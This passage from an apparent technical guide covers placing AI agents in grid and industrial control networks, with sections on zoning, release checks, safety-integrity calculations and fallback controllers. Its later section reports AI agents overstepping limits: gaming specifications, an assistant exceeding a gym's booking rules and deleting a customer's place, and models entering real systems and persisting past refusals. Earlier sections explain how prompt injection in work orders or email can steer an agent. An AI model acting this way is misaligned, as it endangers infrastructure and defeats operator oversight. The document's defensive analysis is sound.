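The business network is the best place to start, because an agent's mistake there cannot move a switch without an operator's help. This arrangement is slower, since the operator has to enter each command by hand. The diode allows data through in only one direction, so the agent cannot request a fresh reading and the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. If the transfer stalls, the agent may plan with outdated grid data, so the software around it should reject data older than, say, two minutes.

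Placing the agent in the buffer zone makes sense once a company wants it to prepare commands or act within limits. The protection then depends on how good the check is and whether the agent has any other route to the equipment.

Placing an agent in the control zone needs a stronger justification. According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so a device may obey any command that reaches it in the right format. An agent on such a network can therefore have far more authority than its designers intended. The advantage of this placement is that the agent keeps working when the company closes the zone's boundary during an attack. Essential functions, according to ISAGCA's overview, must keep working during such a closure, including the operator's ability to see and control the equipment. An agent that reads email should still be kept out of the control zone, and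 a company could get the same advantage more safely with a narrow learned controller that reads only measurements, like the one on the ENEOS distillation column.

### Permitted data can carry an instruction

A conduit limits who may connect and by which protocol. This works well for conventional software, which uses only the parts of a message its programmers chose. A program that imports work orders might read the feeder number and start time and ignore the comment field. An agent also reads the comment, and may change its plan because of it. The conduit's firewall cannot prevent this, because the work order came from an approved server in the approved format.

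Prompt injection exploits this ability. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and nothing in the model reliably keeps them apart. Text from an outsider can therefore change what the agent does, even if the agent was only supposed to read it. The outsider does not need a password, access to the control zone, or knowledge of how the zone works.

In the feeder example, an email can influence the agent in the buffer zone, which then sends a valid command to the release check. Someone with no access to the control zone can therefore affect a switch, even though each conduit carries only what the company approved. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because a person with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that the logs will look legitimate, since the agent acted under its own trusted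 identity.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. A crew leader may write that "the job on 12 is finished", meaning work order 12, and the agent may take it to mean feeder 12. The message is genuine and the sender is authorized, but the agent's plan could still endanger another crew.

Computer scientists studied a simpler version of this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed rules to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. In one version, a program's trust level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read:

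trust in the output = the lowest of (trust in the program, trust in each input)

If a company gives grid data a trust level of 3, work orders 2 and outside email 1, a plan based on all three takes the lowest level, 1, however secure the agent's own zone is. Under this rule, the control zone should treat the plan as it would treat an outside email. The rule is stricter than most companies would like, but it is a sound starting point for deciding what the release check must verify independently.

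Better models do not reliably remove the danger, though Xia's tests of three Claude models suggest they reduce it. ASD's ACSC also recommends filters for hostile instructions but presents such input controls as a partial remedy.

### Limiting what gets through

One-way transfer is the strongest protection against commands from outside, because the agent has no channel for sending them. But its plan still reaches the control room through the operator, and if the operator copies it without checking, the email still influences the switch, only more slowly. Even with a diode, the operator therefore has to check the grid independently.

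Typed commands leave much less room for influence. Suppose the company has 60 remotely controlled switches and the agent may propose to open or close any one of them. It can send only 120 different commands. No text from the email can reach the control zone, and engineers can simulate all 120 commands on the current grid to see which are dangerous. They can also test the 7,080 combinations of two commands on different switches, which catches many pairs that are safe separately but unsafe together. The company could shorten the list further by having the agent choose from 40 complete transfers that engineers had studied in advance.

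An outsider might still get the agent to pick the worst of the 120 permitted commands, and the release check would then have to detect that it is unsafe. The check has its own grid data, so it can detect an overload, but it can't detect that a command would endanger a crew if the crew's position is recorded only in the agent's email.

Splitting the work between two agents can help with this. One agent reads email and work orders and fills in a short form with the feeder, the crew and the expected finishing time. The second reads the forms and the grid data and plans the switching, but never sees the original text. ASD's ACSC also recommends separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what one agent passes to another. Both agents can run on the same model, because the protection comes from their different access.

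The reading agent can still enter a false statement in the form, such as that a crew has left, and the planning agent will accept it as fact. A company can prevent the most dangerous errors by letting information from a less trusted zone add restrictions but never remove them. An email reporting a crew on feeder 12 would then block switching there, but a later email reporting that the crew had left would not lift the block, because only the crew's leader can release the clearance. Someone could misuse this rule to delay work with false reports, but a phone call can usually resolve the delay.

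### An identity and few privileges for each agent

An agent should not use a shared operator account, though many control rooms have them and CISA accepts them for some older systems. If an agent shares a login with operators, investigators cannot tell who opened a switch, and staff cannot withdraw the agent's access without locking out the operators.

ASD's ACSC recommends that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that a company keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to all others. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software because some agents can create new agents to handle parts of a task. Without a register, the new agents may inherit the full rights of the agent that created them. The ACSC also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges and that any delegated rights expire after a set time.

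The agent's privileges should be as narrow as its task allows. The feeder agent needs to read flows and switch positions and to submit proposals for 60 switches. It does not need to read customer accounts, change protection settings or edit its own logs. CISA describes controls this precise, with separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. Systems should also check permissions at every request, because an agent checked only at startup may keep a right that the company has since withdrawn.

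Temporary credentials reduce the risk further. The agent could receive permission to propose changes on one feeder for 20 minutes and lose it when the job ends. A misled agent could then do harm only on that feeder and only for a short time. These measures limit the damage but do not detect that an agent has been misled, because it still logs in with valid credentials and stays within its permissions.

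### The zero-trust guide

CISA published its guide on 29 April 2026 together with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Under zero trust, a system verifies each request by identity, context and risk, even if the user or device is on the right network, and its designers assume that an attacker is already inside. The guide does not mention AI agents, but a company can similarly assume that its agent has already been misled and ask what the agent could do next. This is more useful than asking how likely the agent is to be misled.

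Three of the guide's recommendations bear directly on placement.

- Companies should not connect the identity systems of the business network and OT. An agent that works in both therefore needs two identities, and a stolen office login should not give access to the control side.
- Remote users should enter only through a hardened computer in a buffer zone, where the company can record sessions and limit their duration.
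- Each zone should be able to run by itself, with as little reliance on outside networks as possible.

The guide also requires emergency access, so that operators can reach the equipment even if the normal login fails. This access is sometimes through special accounts with very broad rights, meant for people who have lost their usual means of control. An agent should never have such an account, since a misled agent could use it to bypass every other restriction.

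### Models in the cloud

An agent has at least two parts, which can run in different places. The model takes in text and returns text, while a program around it holds the passwords, calls the tools and sends the commands. Most of the strongest language models run in their suppliers' data centres. If the program runs in the company's buffer zone, a cloud model cannot reach a switch directly. The model can still return a bad proposal, it receives whatever the program sends, and it becomes unavailable when the internet connection fails.

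IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (December 2025) gives guidance on connected devices and cloud functions in industrial plants. It recognizes that one device may now perform functions that used to belong to separate zones, and that a single function may be spread over several devices and a cloud service. Companies therefore have to draw zones around functions as well as hardware. The document also covers how a company and its cloud supplier divide responsibility by contract. For an agent, the contract should specify who may replace the model and how much notice the company gets, because a new model may respond differently to the same email.

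In North America, the rules for cloud services are still unsettled. Companies are already allowed to store sensitive grid information in the cloud, and Mejia's *Grid Transformation* lists the CIP requirements on information protection and access that apply. The rules are harder to apply to control systems. *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, a practitioner's article from Energy Central, recalls that the team behind the current requirements never considered systems outside the company's own sites.

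NERC first tried to cover cloud computing under its existing standards. According to WECC, the drafting team found in August 2025 that this would require too many changes, so it proposed a new series. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes this "100-series" as a parallel and more flexible framework for cloud and third-party environments. The series was still a proposal in April 2026. A utility that wants an agent with control authority now has good reason to run the model on its own computers, as NLR does with its alarm assistant, even if that means using a weaker model.

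### What the standards bodies have said about agents

ISAGCA's *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI* summarizes an ISA paper on industrial AI in general, which presents IEC 62443 as a flexible foundation for securing AI in control systems. It lists data quality, explainability, changes in a model's performance over time and deliberate manipulation as issues for companies to consider. The advice is reasonable, but the summary gives no rule for an agent that reads text in one zone and acts in another.

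*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published by ISA, makes a more specific proposal, though it is not an official ISA position. It presents research by Tim Roxey, NERC's former chief security officer, supported by a group of suppliers that included ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. The briefing would allow generative AI to be used in controlling high-consequence systems only if a person, the "command broker", makes the final decision. It would still allow machine learning with predictable outputs. For the grid, it would restrict any AI that affects the work of balancing authorities and reliability coordinators.

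The suppliers draw this line at determinism, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Determinism does not separate safe systems from dangerous ones very well. A language model with repeatable output will follow the same injected instruction every time, and a predictable controller can make the same error repeatedly.

The briefing's history of nuclear power stations describes a better approach. In the 1990s, engineers wanted to replace analogue circuits with digital ones, but the new software was too large to prove correct. For certain very critical systems, they surrounded the complex device with a simple one that they could test completely. A release check with 120 possible commands applies the same principle to an agent.

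IEC's drafting committee is revising parts of the 62443 series to account for new technologies. In North America, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the emerging risks against which NERC set out to test its binding standards. ASD's ACSC and its partners call the relevant standards for agents immature. Companies do not have to wait for new standards, because Part 3-2 already lets them choose their own risk assessment method. As part of that assessment, they can ask who can write text that an agent in each zone will read. If anyone with an email account can write such text, the agent does not belong in a control zone.

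## Protection systems and the return to control without the agent

An agent with narrow network access can still send a harmful command that both the release check and the operator approve. The protection systems are then the last defence. These are relays on the grid and safety instrumented systems in plants, and they are separate from normal control. Engineers designed them for a certain number of emergencies, but an agent can cause more than that number.

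### What the last layer protects

Relays protect equipment and the people near it, and they may cut off customers to do so. In the earlier example with four parallel lines, the relay on the last line disconnected it to prevent damage, which blacked out the city. A relay also does not react when an agent opens a healthy line, because no reading crosses a limit. If a breaker fails to open during a fault, backup relays have to disconnect neighbouring equipment too, so a larger area loses supply.

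A safety instrumented system does a similar job for an industrial process. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes one that protects a drum collecting gas from equipment that has to release pressure. The drum's outlet is normally closed. When the pressure reaches a set limit, a transmitter signals a logic solver, the computer that triggers a trip. The logic solver then opens a valve so that the gas can flow to a flare and burn. If the valve sticks, a mechanical device that uses no electronics opens at a slightly higher pressure. The transmitter, logic solver and valve together form one safety instrumented function, and a large plant has many of them.

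### The arithmetic of a safety study

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protection systems working correctly when needed. The main standards are IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511. Engineers estimate how often a process will reach a dangerous limit, decide how often they can tolerate an accident, and from these work out how reliable the safety function has to be. The standards sort that reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

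| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per million hours, for functions in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

A demand occurs when the process reaches the limit and the function has to act. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function fails to act. It grows between tests because faults such as a seized valve can go unnoticed. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* therefore defines it as an average over the test interval. For a simple function, this average is roughly half the failure rate times the interval. The parts of the flare system have a combined failure rate of 4.1 per million hours, so testing them every 2,439 hours gives an average probability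 of about 0.005.

The frequency of accidents then follows from one multiplication:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the pressure in a reactor starts to climb once a year. An alarm sounds, and the operator corrects the problem nine times out of ten, so the safety function faces 0.1 demands a year. If its probability of failure is 0.01, the hazard rate is 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), gives one failure in ten as typical for an operator's response to an alarm, and one in 100 as the best that very careful design can achieve.

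Suppose the company now lets an agent run the reactor. The agent might hold the pressure closer to the limit to raise output, or the operators might get out of practice and miss half of the alarms. Either change could raise the demand rate to 0.5 a year. The hazard rate would then be 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years. The accident would be five times as likely as before, even though the safety system has the same parts and passes the same tests. Adding an agent can therefore invalidate a safety study.

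To get back to 1,000 years, the company would need a probability of failure of 0.002, which is well within the SIL 2 range. It could achieve this by testing the function every ten weeks instead of once a year, but testing more often becomes impractical as demands increase. In the flare example, going from two demands a year to 20 raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 and shortens the test interval from about 100 days to ten. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment.

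IEC 61511 also requires a SIL 2 function to keep working after one hardware failure, but only if the function faces more than one demand a year. An agent that raises the rate from 0.8 to 1.2 demands a year could therefore oblige the company to install a second sensor and valve.

The multiplication is an approximation. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) found that it greatly overstates the danger as demands become more frequent. One reason is that a failed function can usually cause only one accident before somebody discovers the fault. The error is small at 0.5 demands a year. If demands arrive at random and staff test the function yearly, a more exact calculation gives one accident in about 235 years instead of 200.

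HSE already has a rule that a failing control system must not place demands on the protection at a rate the designers did not anticipate. Under its guidance, a company may claim no fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system. That is about one in 11 years, close to the 0.1 a year in the example. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes no more than 0.1 demands a year, a company would need about 30 years of operation without a demand. Thirty similar reactors could provide that in a year if nobody changed the model during that time. The ENEOS controller has run only one column, for a few years.

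An agent could also lower the demand rate, meaning how often the protection system has to act, because steadier control keeps a process further from its limits. Companies can check whether the rate has changed without waiting 30 years by counting near approaches, such as pressures above 90% of the trip point, with and without the agent. If near approaches become five times as common with the agent, the safety study probably needs revising.

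### Settings, bypasses and shared sensors

The calculation assumes that nobody changes the safety function. If the reactor is unsafe above 195 degrees and an agent with engineering access raises the trip point from 180 to 200, the function will work as configured but act too late. Its probability of failure for this hazard is then effectively 1, and at 0.5 demands a year the company should expect an accident every two years.

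Bypasses, which staff use to suspend a trip during tests or start-up, have a smaller effect that is easier to overlook. A bypass that is active for 88 hours a year disables the function 1% of the time. This roughly doubles a failure probability of 0.01, and the real effect may be worse because the process is often least stable during start-up. An agent whose goal is to avoid shutdowns has a reason to request bypasses, and each request may look sensible. HSE expects companies to authorize, record and review every override. An agent may draft a bypass request but should not be able to carry it out.

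This was easier to guarantee when safety systems had their own hardware and no connection to the control network. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, notes that integrated control and safety systems are increasingly common, often with shared engineering tools. A few designs run both in the same logic solver and separate them by other means, such as diverse processors. An agent that helps engineers write control programs may therefore have access to a tool that can also change the safety program. Many safety controllers have a key switch that staff must turn by hand before anyone can change the logic. Keeping it locked takes almost no effort, and the protection doesn't depend on the agent's permissions.

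Shared sensors cause a different error. If the agent and the safety function read the same thermometer and it reads 20 degrees too low, the agent heats the reactor too much and the trip comes too late. The formula is based on the demand and the failure being independent, but here one fault causes both. This is the same kind of common-cause failure that can defeat a release check. Separate sensors remove this particular link, and a mechanical relief valve gives further protection because it needs no signal. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, calls for detailed inspection wherever a safety instrumented system is the only means of reducing a risk.

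### Handing control back

A safety trip is expensive and often stressful for the equipment, so a company should take control away from a failing agent well before one happens. Besides thresholds for such a handover, CISA and ASD's ACSC want companies to write the AI's failure states, and how to bypass or replace it, into their existing safety and incident procedures. They leave the details to each company. A plan might look like this:

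| Trigger | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No message from the agent for a set time | Failed software or network link | The conventional controller takes over at the present operating point |
| Missing measurements, or values outside the tested range | Broken sensor or unfamiliar situation | The conventional controller moves to a more cautious setpoint |
| Several refused commands in a row | Misled agent or wrong data | The release check blocks the agent and calls an operator |
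| The process approaches a trip point | Poor control, whatever the reason | A simple controller moves the process away from the limit |
| An operator presses the stop button | Something the software cannot detect | The conventional controller holds the process while the operator investigates |

The conventional controller has to follow the real valve positions while the agent is in charge. Otherwise it may start from an old value and jerk a valve from 60% to 30% open at handover. The agent may also have changed alarm limits or voltage bands for a temporary purpose. Someone has to restore them, which requires a list that the agent cannot edit.

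Whoever takes over needs to know the equipment's present state as well as the remaining steps. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) give the example of a command to open a tank's inlet valve, which is safe when the tank is 50% full and unsafe at 96%. They wrote 15 pairs of cases like this and asked four small language models whether to allow each command. A model scored a point only if it judged both halves of a pair correctly. Given only the command and the safety rules, the models scored zero or one, and the rare successes were random variation. When the researchers added the machine's state, the models scored 13, 11, 4 and 0.

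Larger models would probably do better than these, but no model can tell the two cases apart without the tank level. Neither can a backup agent or a tired operator who inherits a half-finished list. A conventional program that applied the rules to the state got all 15 pairs right. Its perfect score was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers, but it also shows that this kind of check doesn't require a language model.

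### Why stopping halfway can be dangerous

Cutting power is a safe response for many machines. HSE distinguishes such passive protection from active protection, which has to keep doing something, such as supplying emergency cooling. A chemical reactor that produces its own heat often needs active protection. Suppose an agent fills the reactor with one liquid, starts the stirrer and the cooling water, and then feeds in a second liquid over two hours. If the agent fails after one hour, it is sensible to close the feed valve but keep the stirrer running, because the liquids already in the vessel are still reacting. If the stirrer stops, they lose heat more slowly and the temperature may run away.

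The feeder transfer described earlier has a similar weak point. If an agent stops after closing the first switch and before opening the second, the feeders stay connected in a loop. A short circuit could then draw current from both sides, possibly more than the breakers can interrupt. The relay settings may also be unsuitable for the loop.

A release check can cause the same problem by approving the first three steps of a sequence and refusing the fourth. It should simulate the whole sequence before releasing step 1, including a failure after each step. Engineers have to decide in advance, for every step, whether the equipment should hold its position, finish the sequence or return to an earlier state. For a switching order with a crew at work, the right choice is almost always to hold and call the dispatcher. For the feeder loop, it may be to finish, since the second switch is due to operate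 within seconds. If stopping between two steps is unsafe, a conventional program should carry out both as one command.

### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance is a formal version of this fallback. Lui Sha described its best-known form, the simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller runs the process because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers can analyse fully stands by. A third program checks the state of the process against a recovery region, which contains the states from which the simple controller can keep the process safe. The program switches to the simple controller before the process can leave that region, so nobody has to prove that the complex controller is safe.

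Suppose an agent controls the filling of a tank, and the safety system trips at a level of 95%. With the inlet valve fully open, the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. The simple controller does nothing except close the valve, which takes three minutes. The switching program must act while there is still room for everything that could happen next:

switching level = trip level − rise before the next check − rise while the valve closes − meter error

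If the program checks once a minute, the level can rise 2 points before the next check. It rises another 3 points during the three minutes the valve takes to close, because the flow averages half its maximum over that time. Allowing 1 point for disagreement between the two level meters, the program has to take over at 95 − 2 − 3 − 1 = 89%. Below that level the agent can issue any commands, and even the worst sequence will not cause a trip as long as the valve and meters work.

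This protection also brings the demand rate back to the figure in the earlier safety calculation. If the agent would cause 0.5 demands a year and the fallback stops four out of five, 0.1 a year remain. HSE accepts claims no better than one failure in ten demands for a control system that is not built as a safety system, so a company could reasonably claim one in five for the fallback. That claim would need its own evidence, and the fallback must not fail for the same reason as the agent.

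Simplex works less well where no simple action is always safe. Closing one valve protects a tank, but after a storm a grid operator may have to choose which districts to disconnect, and doing nothing also has consequences. Engineers can then apply simplex to individual devices, such as an inverter that returns to a standard voltage curve, but not to the restoration as a whole. Frequent switching is another risk, because the two controllers could alternate all night if the agent regained control as soon as the tank fell to 88%. HSE's guidance says that trips should not reset themselves without good justification. Likewise, a person should have to re-enable the agent.

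Developers of self-driving cars use a related idea. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that detects when an AI component has failed without reporting an error and then triggers a safe state. In industrial plants, the conventional controller can usually still take over. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) describes today's AI as an addition to the traditional architecture, which it calls a limitation because it restricts how far a plant can adapt by itself. This is an advantage for safety, because a company that removes the old control program to simplify the plant loses its best fallback.

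### Keeping people able to take over

When the conventional controller cannot cope, a person must take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about the loss of manual skill but don't measure it, so the best evidence comes from other professions. In a 2014 simulator experiment, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues asked airline pilots to fly without their usual automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognizing a failed instrument.

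A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Both results suggest that control-room operators will remember how to open a breaker but may be slower to work out which one to open.

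Drills should therefore test diagnosis. A drill that begins with an announcement and a stable plant omits the hard part, taking over a sequence that the agent started. A better drill would switch off the agent partway through a task on a simulator, with one false reading on the screen, and measure how long the operator takes to find a safe course of action. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

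The company can then compare the measured time with the time the process allows. In the tank example, the level takes three minutes to rise from 89% to 95% with the valve fully open. If operators need five minutes to understand the situation, they cannot be the first fallback. Operators work well as the second fallback, once the simple controller has closed the valve and they have time to think.

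Staff drills, like proof tests of valves, reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden until the next emergency. As a rule of thumb, HSE recommends testing rarely used protection about ten times as often as the process is likely to need it. By that rule, if an agent fails once a year on average, staff would practise taking over roughly every five weeks. Few companies will want to pay for that on every shift, but short simulator exercises could provide most of the practice.

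### Standards for AI and functional safety

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 were developed around systems whose behaviour engineers can specify and test. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report published in January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. Most agents in this field fall into the second category.

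The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains how the report classifies AI. Usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have kept the two apart. Technology classes indicate whether existing safety standards can cover the AI fully (class I), partly (class II) or not at all (class III). A large language model probably falls into class III. The report also suggests three designs for tolerating errors: a backup without AI, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and several models that vote. Simplex is an example of the first design, and a release check is an example of the second.

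An agent that moves setpoints probably does not qualify for level D, even if it has no connection to the safety system, because it can change how often that system has to act (the demand rate). A company that claims level D for such an agent should have to show that the demand rate has not risen.

A successor with actual requirements, TS 22440, is still in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists a scope for Part 1 that closely follows that of the 2024 report. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification appears, companies have to make their own case under the older standards. Regulators may ask for a lot of evidence, since HSE has long advised treating any learning system in direct control of a process as novel.

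The most detailed recent example of keeping AI separate from protection systems is a design study by Flehmig and colleagues, not an operating plant. Their AI system is for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, which can ignite at concentrations as low as 4% in air. A conventional logic solver closes the valves and stops the pumps when the gas reaches that concentration. Separately, the AI estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts where the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. The forecast takes seconds, while an ordinary fluid simulation takes hours, so operators may be able to act before a shutdown becomes necessary.

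The AI cannot prevent a shutdown, and an operator can override its output. On test data, the AI's average error in hydrogen concentration was about 1.8 times the precision of the sensors. The data came from releases in a test channel, so the accuracy on board a ship is unknown. If the forecasts are good, they would lower the demand rate on the shutdown system. But the design allows both systems to use the same hydrogen sensors, so a sensor that reads too low could hide a leak from the operators and also delay the shutdown.

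## Agent failures that the existing rules do not anticipate

The rules described so far guard against failures that engineers have seen many times, such as a tripped line, a stuck valve or an operator misreading a number. ASD, the Australian agency that led the May 2026 guidance on AI agents, and its partners warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents. Four kinds of failure deserve separate treatment because they are rare or develop slowly in human operators and conventional software. An agent may work around a restriction to finish its task, copies of one agent may make the same error at many sites at once, an agent's behaviour may change after it passes its tests, and agents may pick up bad behaviour from one another. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside control rooms, so nobody knows how often these failures would occur on a grid.

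### Working around a restriction

Developers train agents partly by rewarding completed tasks, so an agent that finds a way around an obstacle earns the reward even if the developer would have objected to its method. This can lead to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a loophole that defeats the goal's purpose. ASD and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts.

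In a small real case in Australia in August 2026, a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to a notice from ASD (2026), the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the removal.

The developers' own reports contain more serious cases. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were doing hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. The model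 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but still treated it as part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. An agent on a grid could make the same mistake with a breaker that responds to its commands and has nearly the right label.

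These incidents are rare among the runs Anthropic examined. It searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. The rate was much higher under less favourable conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its normal practice.

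Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude models got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the impact minimal, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. OpenAI paused internal access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

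None of this happened in a control room. The worst cases involved models told to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A grid agent has a different task, but it will often have its commands blocked, since that is the purpose of a release check.

Persistence weakens such a check. Xia's independent check, described earlier, approved about 3% of unsafe requests under false telemetry. If an agent responds to each refusal with a different unsafe request, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

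1 − 0.97ⁿ

An agent that makes 20 requests has a 46% chance of getting at least one past the check. The real figure may be lower, because a check that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one too. If the agent must stop after its second refusal, the chance is at most 6%. A company should therefore end the task after one or two refusals and hand the problem to an operator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar measure in the company's own tests, where a classifier detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

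IEC 62443 and the release check are the existing safeguards closest to this problem, and they are arguably enough if they are set up correctly. An agent without credentials for the control server cannot gain access through persuasion, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. These are good reasons to rely on hard barriers rather than instructions. However, all four incidents began with a barrier that staff wrongly believed was closed, and utilities misconfigure networks too.

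Barriers also don't stop an agent from exploiting loopholes within its permissions. If a company requires approval for any change above 5 megawatts, an agent can send four changes of 4 megawatts each. An operator would understand that the rule is meant to cover this, but a program that checks each command separately would let all four through without approval. The limit should apply to the total change over a period, such as 5 megawatts in 15 minutes.

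The Mythos 5 case also suggests that an agent's credentials for a simulated grid should not work on the real control server. Most designs for grid agents have the agent try its commands in simulation first, so it regularly switches between the simulated grid and the real one. A label on the screen or a sentence in the prompt is a weak way to distinguish the two. With separate credentials, an agent that mistakes the real grid for the simulation still cannot operate it.

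Monitors should also rely on an agent's actions rather than its explanations. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### The same error at many sites

N-1 security, which requires the grid to withstand any single listed loss, works because separate pieces of equipment rarely fail in the same minute. Operators keep reserves, meaning generators and batteries that can quickly change their output, to cover the largest loss they expect. If one model controls hundreds of sites, errors at different sites are no longer independent. For example, if an electricity market notice gave a time without a time zone, every copy of the agent might misread it the same way and start charging its battery at the evening peak.

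No published case shows this happening on a grid with AI agents. But in the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent attacked the same wrong company in four separate runs of the same exercise. Many small power sources already receive commands through a shared route. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large suppliers, some of which could have let an outsider take over whole fleets. An agent with legitimate control of such a fleet could cause the same kind of disturbance by mistake.

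Consider a grid whose reserves cover a sudden loss of 1,300 megawatts, with an agent that commands batteries of 5 megawatts each.

| What the agent may do | Power lost per battery | Most batteries it may command together |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a discharging battery | 5 MW | 260 |
| Reverse a battery from full discharge to full charge | 10 MW | 130 |

Reversing a battery counts double because the grid loses 5 megawatts of supply and gains 5 megawatts of demand. If the agent's permissions include reversal, the limit is 130 batteries, even if the agent has never reversed one. An agent with 1,000 batteries could remove 10,000 megawatts, almost eight times the reserves. Frequency would fall until automatic relays disconnected customers to save the rest of the grid.

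This leads to a general rule for any agent: a company should limit the agent's permissions so that the grid survives their worst possible use. For batteries, this means

largest change the agent can command before reserves recover ≤ reserves − other losses that may occur at the same time

The last term is easy to forget. If a 1,000-megawatt generator trips, only 300 of the 1,300 megawatts of reserves remain. An agent reading the resulting alarms may make a mistake at that moment because the alarms are unfamiliar. The grid could then tolerate the reversal of only 30 batteries. If the largest generator produces 1,300 megawatts, losing it would leave no reserves to cover the agent's mistake, so the company has to buy more reserves or restrict the agent in another way.

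One option is to limit how fast the agent can change the batteries' output. Suppose a fixed program at each of 1,000 batteries holds changes ordered by the agent to 0.1 megawatts a minute. Even if every battery's output moved in the wrong direction, the total would change by 100 megawatts a minute. A change of 1,300 megawatts would take 13 minutes, which would give operators and automatic generation control time to respond. The batteries could still react to a frequency drop within a second, because a local controller with fixed logic would handle that and the agent would only set their schedules. This seems better than strictly capping the number of batteries per agent, since it lets one agent serve a large fleet.

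Splitting the fleet among several agents does not help by itself. If ten agents control 130 batteries each, every agent complies with the limit, but if all ten run on the same model, they may all misread the same notice. The limit has to apply to everything that could fail for the same reason, including batteries that belong to competing companies with the same software supplier.

The rule also applies to local equipment. If 30 of these batteries connect through a transformer rated at 100 megawatts, only 20 may charge at full power at the same time, however large the national reserves are. Reserves must cover surpluses as well as shortfalls, because a fleet that suddenly switches from charging to discharging produces a surplus.

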